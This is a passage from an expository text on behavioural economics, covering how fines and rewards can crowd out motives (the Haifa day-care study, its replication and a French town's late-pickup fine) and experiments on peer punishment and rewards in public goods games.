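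Workers who fear a loss may also cheat to avoid it. In another experiment in the same review, 259 students searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Some earned €1.50 for each grid they solved, and others received €30 first and returned the part they hadn't earned. When the researchers checked the answers, the second group solved about 2 per cent more grids. When students marked their own work and shredded it, the second group reported solving 76 per cent more, and most of the extra grids must have been falsely reported.

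A restaurant owner who can hide dirt has a similar choice. Suppose cleaning in person takes the owner 100 worth of effort, while hiding the dirt takes 30 and again lowers the chance of getting caught from 0.2 to 0.05. The city pays each owner 150 at the start of the month and takes the money back from those it catches. An owner with no loss aversion leaves the dirt where it is, because hiding it would save only 22.5 on average. With a loss weight of 2, that saving is equivalent to 45, so the owner hides the dirt. Cleaning still isn't worthwhile, because it would save the equivalent of only 60.

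If the owner can't hide anything, a loss weight of 2 halves the prepaid reward the city needs, from 500 to 250, but the city must still pay it to every owner who cleans. With a one-in-five chance of a visit, a reward of 500 paid only after the inspector has seen a clean kitchen costs the city an average of 100 per owner who cleans. Prepaying would be cheaper only if the loss weight were above 5.

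## When a fine is treated as a price

The five-cent bag tax in Maryland roughly halved the share of shoppers who took a disposable bag, so a charge can work even when the money hardly matters to anyone. In the Haifa day-care centres, a small fine for late pickup led more parents to come late. The parents already had reasons to be on time that had nothing to do with paying, and the fine may have weakened those reasons.

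Many people keep a rule because they would feel guilty about breaking it or because others would think less of them. The basic condition leaves these reasons out. When a money incentive weakens such a motive, economists call it crowding out. If a fine takes away more motivation than it adds, people break the rule more often than before.

### Ten day-care centres

Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa from January to June 1998. Each looked after about 35 children aged one to four, charged 1,400 shekels a month per child (about $380) and closed at four in the afternoon. The contract with parents didn't mention lateness. If a parent was late, a teacher stayed with the child. The teachers took turns doing this as part of their job. Few parents came later than half past four.

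For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then picked six centres at random, and at the start of the fifth week the managers there put up a notice that parents who arrived more than ten minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, on top of the monthly bill. The money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had waited. At the start of the seventeenth week the managers cancelled the fine and told any parent who asked that it had been a trial. The other four centres never had a fine.

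The ten-shekel fine for late parents was about $2.70, much less than the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. A baby-sitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a late parent paid roughly the market price of half an hour's child care.

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
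| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

In a centre of 34 children, eight late pick-ups a week is about one in twenty, and 18.5 is about one in nine. (Gneezy and Rustichini describe the new level as almost twice the old one. Their weekly counts, averaged as in the table, come out a little above that.)

The sample is small, but lateness rose in all six centres that had the fine, and it rose more in each of them than in any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, chance would produce that result about once in 210 tries. One weakness is that the researchers dropped two of the original twelve centres because their records were incomplete.

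### What parents may have learned

Any explanation has to account for why lateness rose when the fine was introduced and didn't fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two, one based on information and the other on guilt.

The information explanation starts from a gap in the contract, which didn't specify what would happen if parents were late too often. The owner might put up with it, or she might expel the child. In Gneezy and Rustichini's model, half of owners are severe and can expel a child, and the other half are mild and can do nothing worse than charge a fine. Parents can't tell which kind they are dealing with, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither kind would act. An owner who announces a fine reveals that she is mild. Parents then know that the fine is the worst that can happen, and since being late is worth more to them than the fine, they are late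 as often as they like. Cancelling the fine doesn't restore their caution, because they still know that she is mild.

Suppose being late is worth 15 to a parent, and expulsion would cost that parent 1,000. If the parent thinks one more late arrival carries a 5 per cent chance of expulsion, the expected penalty is 50, and the parent comes on time. After the notice, the parent thinks the only penalty is the fine of 10, so being late leaves the parent 5 ahead. The parent's choice still follows the basic condition, because adding the fine lowered the penalty the parent expects from 50 to 10.

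The slow rise over three or four weeks fits this account, since parents would test the owner's patience a little at a time. The model depends on severe owners never starting with a fine. The notice would not reassure a parent who has dealt with institutions that warn, then fine, then expel.

### Guilt that money replaces

According to the guilt explanation, parents at first saw the teacher's waiting as a kindness and tried not to take advantage of it. Once the extra time had a price, they saw it as a service like the rest of the day's care and felt no shame in buying it.

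Suppose a parent feels guilt worth 25 about each late arrival. With no fine, the parent is late only when the extra time is worth more than 25, for example because of an important meeting. If the centre introduces a fine of 10 and it replaces the guilt, the parent is late whenever the extra time is worth more than 10. This adds late arrivals on afternoons when the extra time is worth between 10 and 25, which guilt used to prevent.

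| | Guilt | Fine | Parent is late when the extra time is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Small fine | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fine equal to the old guilt | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Large fine | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fine cancelled, guilt still gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fine above 25 deters this parent better than guilt did. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They mention that many American day-care centres charge a large fee that rises with the length of the delay, and that these centres seem to have few late parents, though the study didn't measure this.

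A fine may also replace only part of the guilt. If it removes a share k of guilt worth m, the parent is late when the extra time is worth more than F + (1 − k)m. Without the fine, the threshold was m. The fine therefore makes lateness more common if

**F < km**

If half of the parent's guilt survives, only fines below 12.5 backfire.

This explanation does not easily fit the last row of the table. Lateness in Haifa hardly changed after the fine was cancelled, but it should have risen if the guilt had gone for good and fallen if the guilt had come back. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people who have begun to treat something as a commodity go on doing so, and take a lot of it when the price is zero. They concede that they need three separate social norms to explain three facts, which weakens the theory. They could not rule out either explanation, and both may be partly true.

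In the restaurant example, suppose the owner's pride in the kitchen is worth 110 a month. Cleaning costs 100, so the owner cleans without a fine. The city then introduces a fine of 400 and inspects one month in five, so the expected penalty is 80 a month. If the fine replaces the pride, the owner stops cleaning. A fine of 500 would be just enough to get the owner to clean again. If the owner had cared only about money, a fine slightly too small would have had no effect, but here it is worse than no fine because the owner was already cleaning.

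### Paying too little

Rewards can crowd out other motives in the same way. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each to take a 50-question test similar to an IQ test. They offered some students extra money for each correct answer and didn't mention extra money to the rest. In another experiment, 90 pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. Some pairs got a commission, and others only heard that the cause was important.

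| Test: extra pay per correct answer | Average correct answers | Collection: commission | Average collected (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | None | 239 |
| 0.10 shekels | 23.1 | 1% | 154 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 10% | 219 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | – | – |

In both experiments the smallest payment gave the worst result. In the test, paying 1 shekel per answer produced better results than paying nothing, as economists would expect. In the collection, students on a 10 per cent commission collected only about as much as the unpaid pairs.

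Neither drop is strong evidence on its own. If the smallest payment made no real difference compared with no payment, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in eleven in the test and one time in ten in the collection. But the two experiments found the same pattern with very different tasks. Much of the difference came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the forty students offered 0.10 shekels got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the forty who were told nothing about pay. Nine pairs on the 1 per cent commission collected nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs.

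Gneezy and Rustichini also tested whether people predict this effect. They told 53 other students that each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer by a student taking the test, and let them choose whether to give that student 0.10 of it. Forty-six chose to pay. Based on the averages in the table, an unpaid student would have earned them 28.4 shekels and a paid one 20.8 after the payment, so paying reduced their earnings by more than a quarter. In the collection experiment, 19 of 25 students made the same mistake.

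### Attempts to repeat the result

The day-care study quickly became famous, and some economists doubted it. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein wrote that he knew Israel as a country where people rarely enforce rules, and found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described. He objected that nobody had checked the research assistant's records, and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers.

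Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) responded in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* with a new experiment that took up some of Rubinstein's suggestions. The managers agreed that he could telephone them, and one of the researchers asked randomly chosen parents whether the centres collected the fines, which they did. Ten centres again took part, four of them without a fine, and the experiment ran for 18 weeks this time. The fine was again 10 shekels because the organisation the centres belonged to recommended either that amount or nothing.

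Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine and stayed level in the other four. After the fine ended, lateness in the six centres rose further, as the last row of the guilt table predicts. The researchers also recorded each family separately and found the largest increase among families who had often been late before the fine. This fits the information explanation well, since those families were probably closest to the limit of what an owner would tolerate and had the most to gain from learning where it was. The study makes it much less likely that careless records caused the first result. But it comes from the same researchers using the same design, and they reported it only in a short note with simple statistical tests, which they said were not entirely correct for such data.

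*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, found the opposite in surveys. The researchers presented the day-care study as a short story to Americans and others on MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how they would behave. Each respondent read, at random, about one of two fines or a measure that appealed to social norms. People who read about a fine said they would be late less often. A similar survey found that fines also reduced income tax cheating, although Gneezy and Rustichini had warned that tougher tax enforcement might not work as a government expects. The answers showed very little sign that the fines had weakened social motives, and they returned to their original level when the fine in the story ended.

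These surveys measure what people expect to do. The students in *Pay Enough* were confident but wrong about how a small payment would affect others, and people may be just as wrong about how a small fine would affect them. Someone reading about an imaginary teacher also feels little guilt for a fine to remove. But if parents generally saw a fine as permission to be late, their answers would probably show at least some sign of it.

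### A French town where the fine worked

The best-documented late-pickup fine that seems to have worked is from Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people near Paris. The town runs 32 after-school centres, which close at half past six, and it began fining late parents in January 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). Recorded late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

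The fine differed from the one in Haifa in almost every respect:

- **Size.** It ran from 1 euro per quarter of an hour for the poorest families to 10 euros for the richest. Two parents on the minimum wage with two children paid 12 euros for an hour, when the minimum wage was 9.43 euros an hour. While designing the scheme, the town had discussed making lateness dearer than a nanny.
- **Length of the delay.** Every extra quarter of an hour cost more. The town forgave a family's first delay of up to 15 minutes, but charged for it after all if there was a second.
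- **Worst case.** The town warned that it could exclude the children of parents who kept coming late, without saying exactly when. It had not yet excluded anybody.
- **Preparation.** A working group of parents, centre directors, councillors and officials spent a year on the plan. The letter to families stressed the strain on staff, who had families of their own. Two people complained.

Each of these measures should help if either explanation of the Haifa result is right. The fine was large enough to deter parents even if they felt much less guilt, the letter gave them a reason to keep feeling some guilt, and the threat of exclusion left them unsure how bad the consequences could get. Because the town did everything at once, Deschamps and Pénin could not tell how much each measure contributed.

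Asnières had no comparison group either. All 32 centres introduced the fine on the same day, so nobody knows how lateness would have changed without it. The 2012 figure is also an estimate. Only 11 centres had kept complete records for that year, and Deschamps and Pénin scaled up the 659 late pick-ups at those centres to cover all 32. Directors had less reason to record every delay before the fine, which would make the true fall larger than estimated. But the centres that kept careful records may have had the worst lateness that year, which would make it smaller.

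At the same 11 centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157. Lateness rose in three of them, which had been among the lowest in 2012. That looks partly like ordinary fluctuation, in which low numbers tend to rise and high ones to fall. The average delay fell only from 14 minutes to 12.9, and by May it was above the 2012 average. The fall of about 40 per cent in late pick-ups is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain.

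Lateness was also rarer in Asnières before the fine, at 0.6 per cent of pick-ups by Deschamps and Pénin's estimate, against about 5 per cent in Haifa. Most parents in Asnières already thought lateness was wrong, and the mayor was complaining about the few who didn't. He told the council about a parent who had been seen out shopping, then collected the child an hour late and didn't apologise. A fine can't crowd out much guilt in a parent like that. In the second Israeli study, however, the families who got worse were the habitually late ones, which suggests that the size of the French fine and the threat behind it mattered too.

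### What people infer from an incentive

A fine or a reward can change what people think of whoever set it, of the task and of each other. Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* focuses on reputation. In their theory, people differ in how much they care about others and how greedy they are, and they want to look good to others or to themselves. A reward gives people another reason to do a good deed, so the deed becomes weaker evidence of good character.

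Suppose a town has 100 people, and each would lose 25 in time and discomfort by giving blood. Being seen as certainly generous is worth 20 to each of them, or 10 if others think there is only an even chance that they are generous. Forty really are generous and get a further 10 of satisfaction from giving. Twenty others are keen on money.

With no payment, a generous donor gains 20 + 10 − 25 = 5, and anyone else would lose 5. So only the forty generous people give blood, and everybody can see that donors are generous.

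The clinic now pays 40 per donation. The twenty people who are keen on money start to come. If the generous people kept coming as well, only two donors in three would be generous, and a donor's good name would be worth 13.3 instead of 20. A generous donor who has no use for the money would then end up 1.7 worse off, and stays at home. The clinic has twenty donors instead of forty, and it has to pay them. (Donors now look mercenary, and give up 10 in reputation compared with people who stay at home, but the payment still leaves them 5 ahead.)

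This example depends heavily on the assumption that the generous people don't value the money. If the money were worth 40 to them too, all sixty would give blood. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors might reduce donations. Teixeira's *Fines vs. Fees* (2024) reports that when Mellström and Johannesson tested this in 2008, payment reduced donations among women, but the overall results were mixed. Deschamps and Pénin cite a Swiss study in which residents were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation.

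A fine can also make punctuality a weaker sign of consideration for the teacher, because a parent who arrives on time may only be trying to save 10 shekels.

Bénabou and Tirole also distinguish between honour, which people earn by doing what few others do, and stigma, which they suffer for failing to do what nearly everyone does. Punctuality in Haifa mostly involved stigma, since about 95 per cent of pick-ups were on time. As more parents come late, each late parent stands out less, and lateness becomes easier for the next one. Lateness can then settle at either of two levels, with almost nobody late or with many people late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a similar effect, in which a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to hurry, because a teacher already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for another. A fine that pushed a few parents into lateness might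 have shifted a whole centre to the higher level, where it would stay after the fine was removed.

An earlier model by the same two economists, from 2003, covers cases where the person setting an incentive knows something that the person responding to it doesn't. Suppose a worker would get 30 of enjoyment and pride from a task but doesn't know whether the burden of the effort will be 10 or 40. If the worker thinks both are equally likely, the average burden is 25 and the worker accepts the task. Suppose also that employers usually offer a bonus only for tasks they know are hard. A worker who is offered a bonus therefore concludes that the burden will be 40. With a bonus of 5, the worker would get a total of only 35 and refuses, although the same worker would have accepted with no bonus. A bonus of 20 is enough, but if the employer later withdraws it, the worker still believes the task is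 hard and stops.

This is a more general form of the information explanation for the Haifa results. Parents who saw the notice could also have concluded that lateness was common, since a centre where everyone was punctual would have little need for a fine.

### A fine that the investor holds back

People may care about why someone chose to threaten them, even when the threat does them little harm. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested this with a trust game. Two strangers, an investor and a trustee, each start with ten units of money. The investor can send the trustee any part of the ten, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much, if any, to send back. The investor also states a desired return.

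An investor who sends all 10 leaves the trustee with 40. If the trustee returns 20, each ends with 20, twice what they started with. A trustee who cared only about money would return nothing, so any amount returned measures fairness or gratitude.

In one version of the game, the investor could also threaten in advance to fine a trustee who returned less than the investor had asked for. Trustees returned more to investors who could have threatened a fine but didn't than to investors who made the threat, because holding back showed trust and trustees rewarded it. Under the basic condition, investors should have made the threat, since a fine can only strengthen the trustee's reason to pay.

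Fehr and Rockenbach found that threats that revealed greed destroyed cooperation almost completely, while trustees who thought a threat fair cooperated as before. An investor who sent 10 and threatened a fine to get 20 back would be asking for an equal split. One who used the same threat to get 30 back would leave the trustee with 10, no better off than before the game.

In the trust game, one person chooses to threaten another. A driver fined under a general speeding law has less reason to take it as a personal insult, which may partly explain why heavier speeding fines reduced reoffending in Finland and Florida. The day-care notice was closer to the trust game, because it came from a manager whom parents saw every day. In Asnières, parents had helped to design the fine, and the town took care to explain that it wasn't meant to raise money.

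### When a penalty strengthens the motive

Economists call it crowding in when a penalty makes people care more about the rule. Laboratory experiments suggest that a fine has this effect on some people and the opposite effect on others, so an average effect near zero can hide strong reactions in both directions.

In a simple example, four parents use a childcare centre. Two would feel guilt equivalent to losing 25 if they collected their children late, and two would feel none. In each pair, one parent values being late at 15 and the other at 22. With no fine, the two parents who feel no guilt are late. The centre then introduces a fine of 20, which replaces any guilt. Now the two parents who value being late at 22 are late, and the other two are on time.

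| Parent | No fine | Fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt of 25, lateness worth 15 | on time | on time |
| Guilt of 25, lateness worth 22 | on time | late |
| No guilt, lateness worth 15 | late | on time |
| No guilt, lateness worth 22 | late | late |

Two parents are late either way, and an owner who only counted late arrivals would conclude that the fine had done nothing.

For *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (2019), Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup paid people in advance for agreeing to do a tedious job. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some people could break it for free, some had to pay the partner a small sum, and some had to pay in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three cases. But when breaking the agreement required a payment, people who had scored as caring about others on a separate measure did the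 job less often, and people who cared mainly about themselves did it more often.

The researchers then sent the payment to the experimenter instead of the partner. This time the penalty made the people who cared about others more likely to keep the agreement. The likely reason is that paying the partner looks like compensation that settles the matter, while paying a third party leaves the partner no better off and can only be a punishment. In Haifa the money went to the owner, the other party to the parents' contract. Giving the fines to a charity might have worked better, though nobody seems to have tried it.

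Teixeira tested whether it matters if people pay before or after breaking a rule. In an online game, each participant could take money from another person. Some were told they had to pay a fixed sum before taking anything (a fee, in Teixeira's terms), and others that they would pay the same sum afterwards (a fine). In both cases the actual payment came at the end of the experiment, so only the description differed. A fee looks more like a price than a fine, so if the guilt explanation is right, it should deter people less.

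The fee clearly reduced the total amount that people took, while the fine had no clear effect. Both made some participants stop taking money altogether, the fee more so, but both also led those who still took money to take more. When there was a penalty, participants thought that fewer people would take money but that taking a large amount was more acceptable.

Part of that increase might have nothing to do with guilt. Someone who has 200, faces a person with 800 and wants an equal split will take 300. If taking anything costs 100, they have to take 350 to leave both with 450. To allow for this, Teixeira compared each choice with a case in which the person started 100 poorer and faced no penalty. People who took money still took more when there was a penalty. The change in what people thought acceptable explains some of this, but it is still unclear why the fee did better than the fine.

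The penalty in this game was flat, like the Haifa fine, so it provided no marginal deterrence. Asnières, by contrast, charged for each quarter of an hour, so a parent who was already late still saved money by hurrying.

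## Punishments and rewards given by other participants

In the cartel experiment, players paid to report partners who had cheated them. Many everyday rules depend entirely on this kind of punishment between equals. For example, flatmates have to get each other to wash up, and fishermen who share a lake have to stop each other from overfishing it.

Suppose several restaurants on the same street share a reputation. Each clean kitchen brings a few more customers to all of them, but only its owner pays for the cleaning. The owners would all be better off if everyone cleaned, yet each does best by leaving it to the others.

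### The public goods game

Economists study such situations with the public goods game. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays every member 0.4 tokens, whoever contributed it. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

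| | Member contributes 20 | Member contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The other three contribute 20 each | 32 | 44 |
| The other three contribute nothing | 8 | 20 |

A member who keeps the tokens ends up with 12 more than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But if all four keep their tokens, each has 20 instead of the 32 they would have if all contributed. Economists call someone who benefits from the project without contributing a free-rider.

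Repeating the game doesn't get people to contribute if they care only about money and know which round is the last. In that round, contributing can't encourage others to contribute later, so everyone keeps their tokens, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. In practice, people usually start by contributing around half their tokens and then cut back. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) point out in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* that a member who is angry with one free-rider can respond only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors.

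### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter let group members see what the others had contributed and then pay to reduce the others' earnings. In the version by Herrmann and colleagues, each token a member spends on punishment reduces the target's earnings by three tokens.

Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, so the contributors have 24 tokens each and the free-rider has 44. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 they would have had by contributing.

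The punishment also costs the group 24 tokens, 6 from the punishers and 18 from the free-rider. A city's fine moves money to the treasury, but in these experiments the tokens disappear. If the free-rider contributes from then on, the group earns 128 a round instead of 116, so it recovers the loss in two rounds. After that it gains, as long as the threat of punishment alone keeps everyone contributing.

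This arithmetic suggests that peer punishment raises earnings only in groups that stay together for a while, and the early experiments support this. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, members earned less with punishment than without it in the first round, but about 20 per cent more by the last. Gächter and colleagues found in 2008 that punishment lowered total earnings in a 10-round game but greatly raised them in a 50-round game.

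Many people punish free-riders, though someone who cares only about money would never do so. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two saves 2 tokens and benefits just as much if the free-rider reforms. Students in Boston spent an average of 2.74 tokens on each member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they themselves had. Three members punishing at that rate would take about 25 tokens from a free-rider, twice the gain from free-riding.

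### Rewards against punishments

Members could also pay to reward each other. *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2003) compared rewards, punishments and both together in a simpler two-person game. A proposer divided 240 cents and had to give the responder at least 40. Some responders could then pay to raise the proposer's earnings, some could pay to lower them, some could do either and some could do neither. Each cent spent changed the proposer's earnings by 5 cents.

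Nobody met the same partner twice, so responders had nothing to gain by spending money to reward or punish proposers, but many did so anyway. Rewards alone had little influence on proposers' behavior, punishments alone had some, and the two together had a large effect. Andreoni and colleagues were surprised that responders' willingness to pay for rewards also depended on whether they could punish.

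Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, made a similar comparison in the public goods game, with nine groups of four for each set of rules. After ten ordinary rounds, members played ten more in which they received six extra tokens, worth 10 cents each. They could keep these tokens or spend them on other members. Each token spent raised or lowered another member's earnings by 10 cents, depending on the rules.

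- With rewards alone, contributions rose at first but later fell below those of groups with no rewards or punishments.
- With punishments alone, contributions stayed up. The groups lost money at first because punishing cost more than it gained, and came out ahead only in later rounds.
- With both, contributions and earnings were the highest.

At first, members rewarded more often than they punished, but they stopped rewarding sooner. Part of the reason may be that a reward works only if somebody keeps paying it, whereas a successful threat costs nothing.

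Rand and colleagues got a different result when 192 people played in groups of four for 50 rounds. The contribution rules were the same as in the table above, but members could recognise each other from one round to the next and didn't know when the game would end. National Geographic's *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* reports that average contributions fell from 14 tokens to 8 without rewards or punishments, but stayed equally high with rewards, punishments or both. As the game went on, people used rewards more and punishments less.

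| | Andreoni and colleagues | Sefton and colleagues | Rand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | New each time | Same group, but nobody could tell who was who | Same group, and members could recognise each other |
| Gain to the receiver for each unit spent on a reward | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Rewards alone | Little effect | Faded | Kept contributions up |
| Punishments alone | Some effect | Kept contributions up | Kept contributions up |
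| Both | Dramatic effect | Best result | No better than rewards alone |

Groups that could reward also earned more than groups that could only punish. Much of the difference came from the reward itself, which cost the giver 4 and brought the receiver 12. If all four members rewarded each other in a round, each would spend 12 and receive 36, a gain of 24, compared with a gain of 12 each from full contributions to the project. When Rand and colleagues measured earnings as a share of the most a group could have earned, rewards and punishments did about equally well.

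The advantage of rewards in this experiment therefore applies to favours that help the receiver more than they burden the giver, such as covering a sick colleague's shift. A cash bonus only moves money from one person to another, as the rewards did in the experiment by Sefton and colleagues.

When members of Rand's groups could both reward and punish, the groups that punished more earned less and didn't contribute more. Rand and colleagues conclude that people who deal with each other repeatedly do better to rely on rewards. But their game differed from Sefton's in length, in whether members could recognise each other and in what a reward was worth, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered.

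### The pooled evidence

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange pooled 187 comparisons between groups with rewards or punishments and groups with neither. They left out experiments that used both at once. The table shows the average increase in cooperation, in standard deviations.

| | Punishments | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| People meet only once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
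| Repeated rounds | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Punishing or rewarding costs the giver money | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| It costs nothing | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Participants give it | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| The experimenter imposes it | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The difference between punishments and rewards in the top row could be due to chance, and it almost disappears in repeated games. These averages measure only how much people cooperated. Balliet and colleagues note that an incentive can increase cooperation and still be a wasteful way to get it.

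Punishment raises cooperation much more when the same people interact repeatedly. In experiments that followed Fehr and Gächter's design, it raised cooperation by 1.02 standard deviations when the group stayed together and by 0.37 when its members changed every round.

The results on cost are unexpected, since people should punish more often when it is free. Balliet and colleagues suggest that people respond better to someone who pays to punish or reward, because paying shows concern for the group. But in most experiments with free incentives, the experimenter imposed them, so the effect of cost is hard to separate from the effect of who gives the incentive. When Balliet and colleagues controlled for cost, it no longer mattered who gave the incentive.

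*The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) is a meta-analysis of cases where outsiders step in to punish, reward or compensate. On average, these interventions had a medium-to-large effect on prosocial behavior, and the effect was larger when the intervention was heavier and more likely. Neither the cost of the intervention nor the choice between punishing, rewarding and compensating made a clear difference.

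Evidence is mixed on whether punishment works better when each token spent on it takes more from the target. Balliet and colleagues compared experiments that had different people and rules, and found almost the same effect whether a token took one, two, three or four from the target (0.87, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.90). But many studies that varied the strength of punishment directly have found that stronger punishment works better.

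### Punishing the people who cooperate

Balliet and colleagues found that punishment had an average effect of 1.27 in Australian studies and none in Russian ones. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found a likely reason. In some cities, people engaged in what the researchers call antisocial punishment, punishing members who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as they punished free-riders.

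| City, from least to most antisocial punishment | Average contribution without punishment, out of 20 | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no clear difference to contributions. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed.

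Antisocial punishment, in which contributors are punished, weakens the incentive to contribute because it narrows the gap between what free-riders and contributors expect to lose. A free-rider saves 12 by keeping the tokens. If free-riders expect to lose 18 in punishment and contributors expect to lose nothing, contributing is more profitable. If contributors expect to lose 9 as well, the gap is only 9, which is less than the 12 saved, so free-riding is more profitable again.

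Revenge seems to be a common motive. Herrmann and colleagues didn't tell participants which group members had punished them, but people who had received more punishment in one round spent more in the next on punishing those who contributed at least as much as they did. This pattern was reasonably clear in nine of the 16 cities. The punished participants may have guessed that the high contributors were responsible. Others may have wanted to end up with more than the people they punished, since spending one token took three from somebody else.

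Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These comparisons between student groups in a small number of countries can't establish causes. Still, they suggest that people can't easily replace weak courts by punishing each other, because private punishment seems to work worst where courts are weak.

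### When punishing costs more than it gains

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest experiments on peer punishment, published in *Science* as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*. They recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of a public goods game at once, including group size, the number of rounds, whether members could chat, and how much punishment cost the punisher and the person punished. Each version with punishment was paired with an otherwise identical version without it.

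Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what people had, and from 74 to 82 per cent when Alsobay and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 new pairs of games. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set of games and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. The second fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

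The effect of punishment in individual versions of the game often differed widely from these averages. The results from the new games are more reliable because 8 to 12 groups played each version. In those games, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Alsobay and colleagues used the first set of games to build a statistical model, which predicted about half of the variation in the new games. They also asked 553 people, including 53 academics, to make the same predictions. None of them did better than the model, and the academics did no better than the others.

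Whether members could chat was about three times as important to the predictions as any other feature. Chatting may let a group agree on what it expects and who deserves punishment, so that members don't retaliate at random or all punish the same free-rider. Longer games made punishment more useful only when people could chat. Allowing rewards as well as punishments consistently helped, which supports Sefton and colleagues more than Rand's finding that the combination adds nothing.

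Punishment worked better when the tokens began in the common project and members could withdraw as many as they liked, and worse when they had to withdraw all or none. The harm done by each unit of punishment had almost no influence on the model's predictions. Alsobay and colleagues say this could mean that the setting matters more than the severity, or that the model had picked up accidental patterns in the first set of games.

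### Announcing the punishment first

In most of these experiments, people decided whether to punish after seeing what the others had done. Someone with authority over another person can announce the penalty beforehand. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, tested this with 216 students who took turns as employer and worker, with a new pairing in each round. (The instructions used neutral words.)

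The employer had 100 points and chose a wage of 20 to 90. The worker, who had 20 points, then chose an effort level from 0 to 3, which cost 0, 4, 10 or 18 points. Each step up earned the employer 30 points. A worker who cared only about money would make no effort, but many workers rewarded a good wage with more effort, so the wage was partly a sign of trust.

Some employers could also spend up to 5 points on punishing low effort. Under weak punishment, each point spent took 1 point from the worker, so the employer could threaten a loss of up to 5 points, enough to make only the first level of effort worthwhile. Under strong punishment, each point spent took 3 points from the worker, and a threatened loss of 15 could make the second level worthwhile.

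| | Average wage | Average effort | Gain from the effort, after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 48.7 | 1.06 | 26.3 |
| Weak, announced beforehand | 32.9 | 0.59 | 10.2 |
| Strong, announced beforehand | 36.0 | 1.30 | 26.8 |
| Strong, chosen after seeing the effort | 50.0 | 1.12 | 22.5 |

Weak punishment announced in advance cut effort by almost half. Aquino and colleagues found that this was mainly because employers who could threaten workers paid them less, and workers responded with less effort. At the same wage, workers made about as much effort with the weak threat as with no threat. Paying less made sense for an employer who cared only about money, because even where workers responded most, an extra 10 points of wage brought the employer only 8.4 points.

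Few workers seem to have acted out of spite, unlike in the trust game, where greedy threats destroyed cooperation. Under the weak threat, workers chose less effort than the punishment made worthwhile on only 21 of 180 occasions.

Employers also designed penalties poorly. When punishment was weak, 63 per cent of their announced schedules gave the worker no financial reason to make any effort. Some schedules punished moderate effort the same as no effort.

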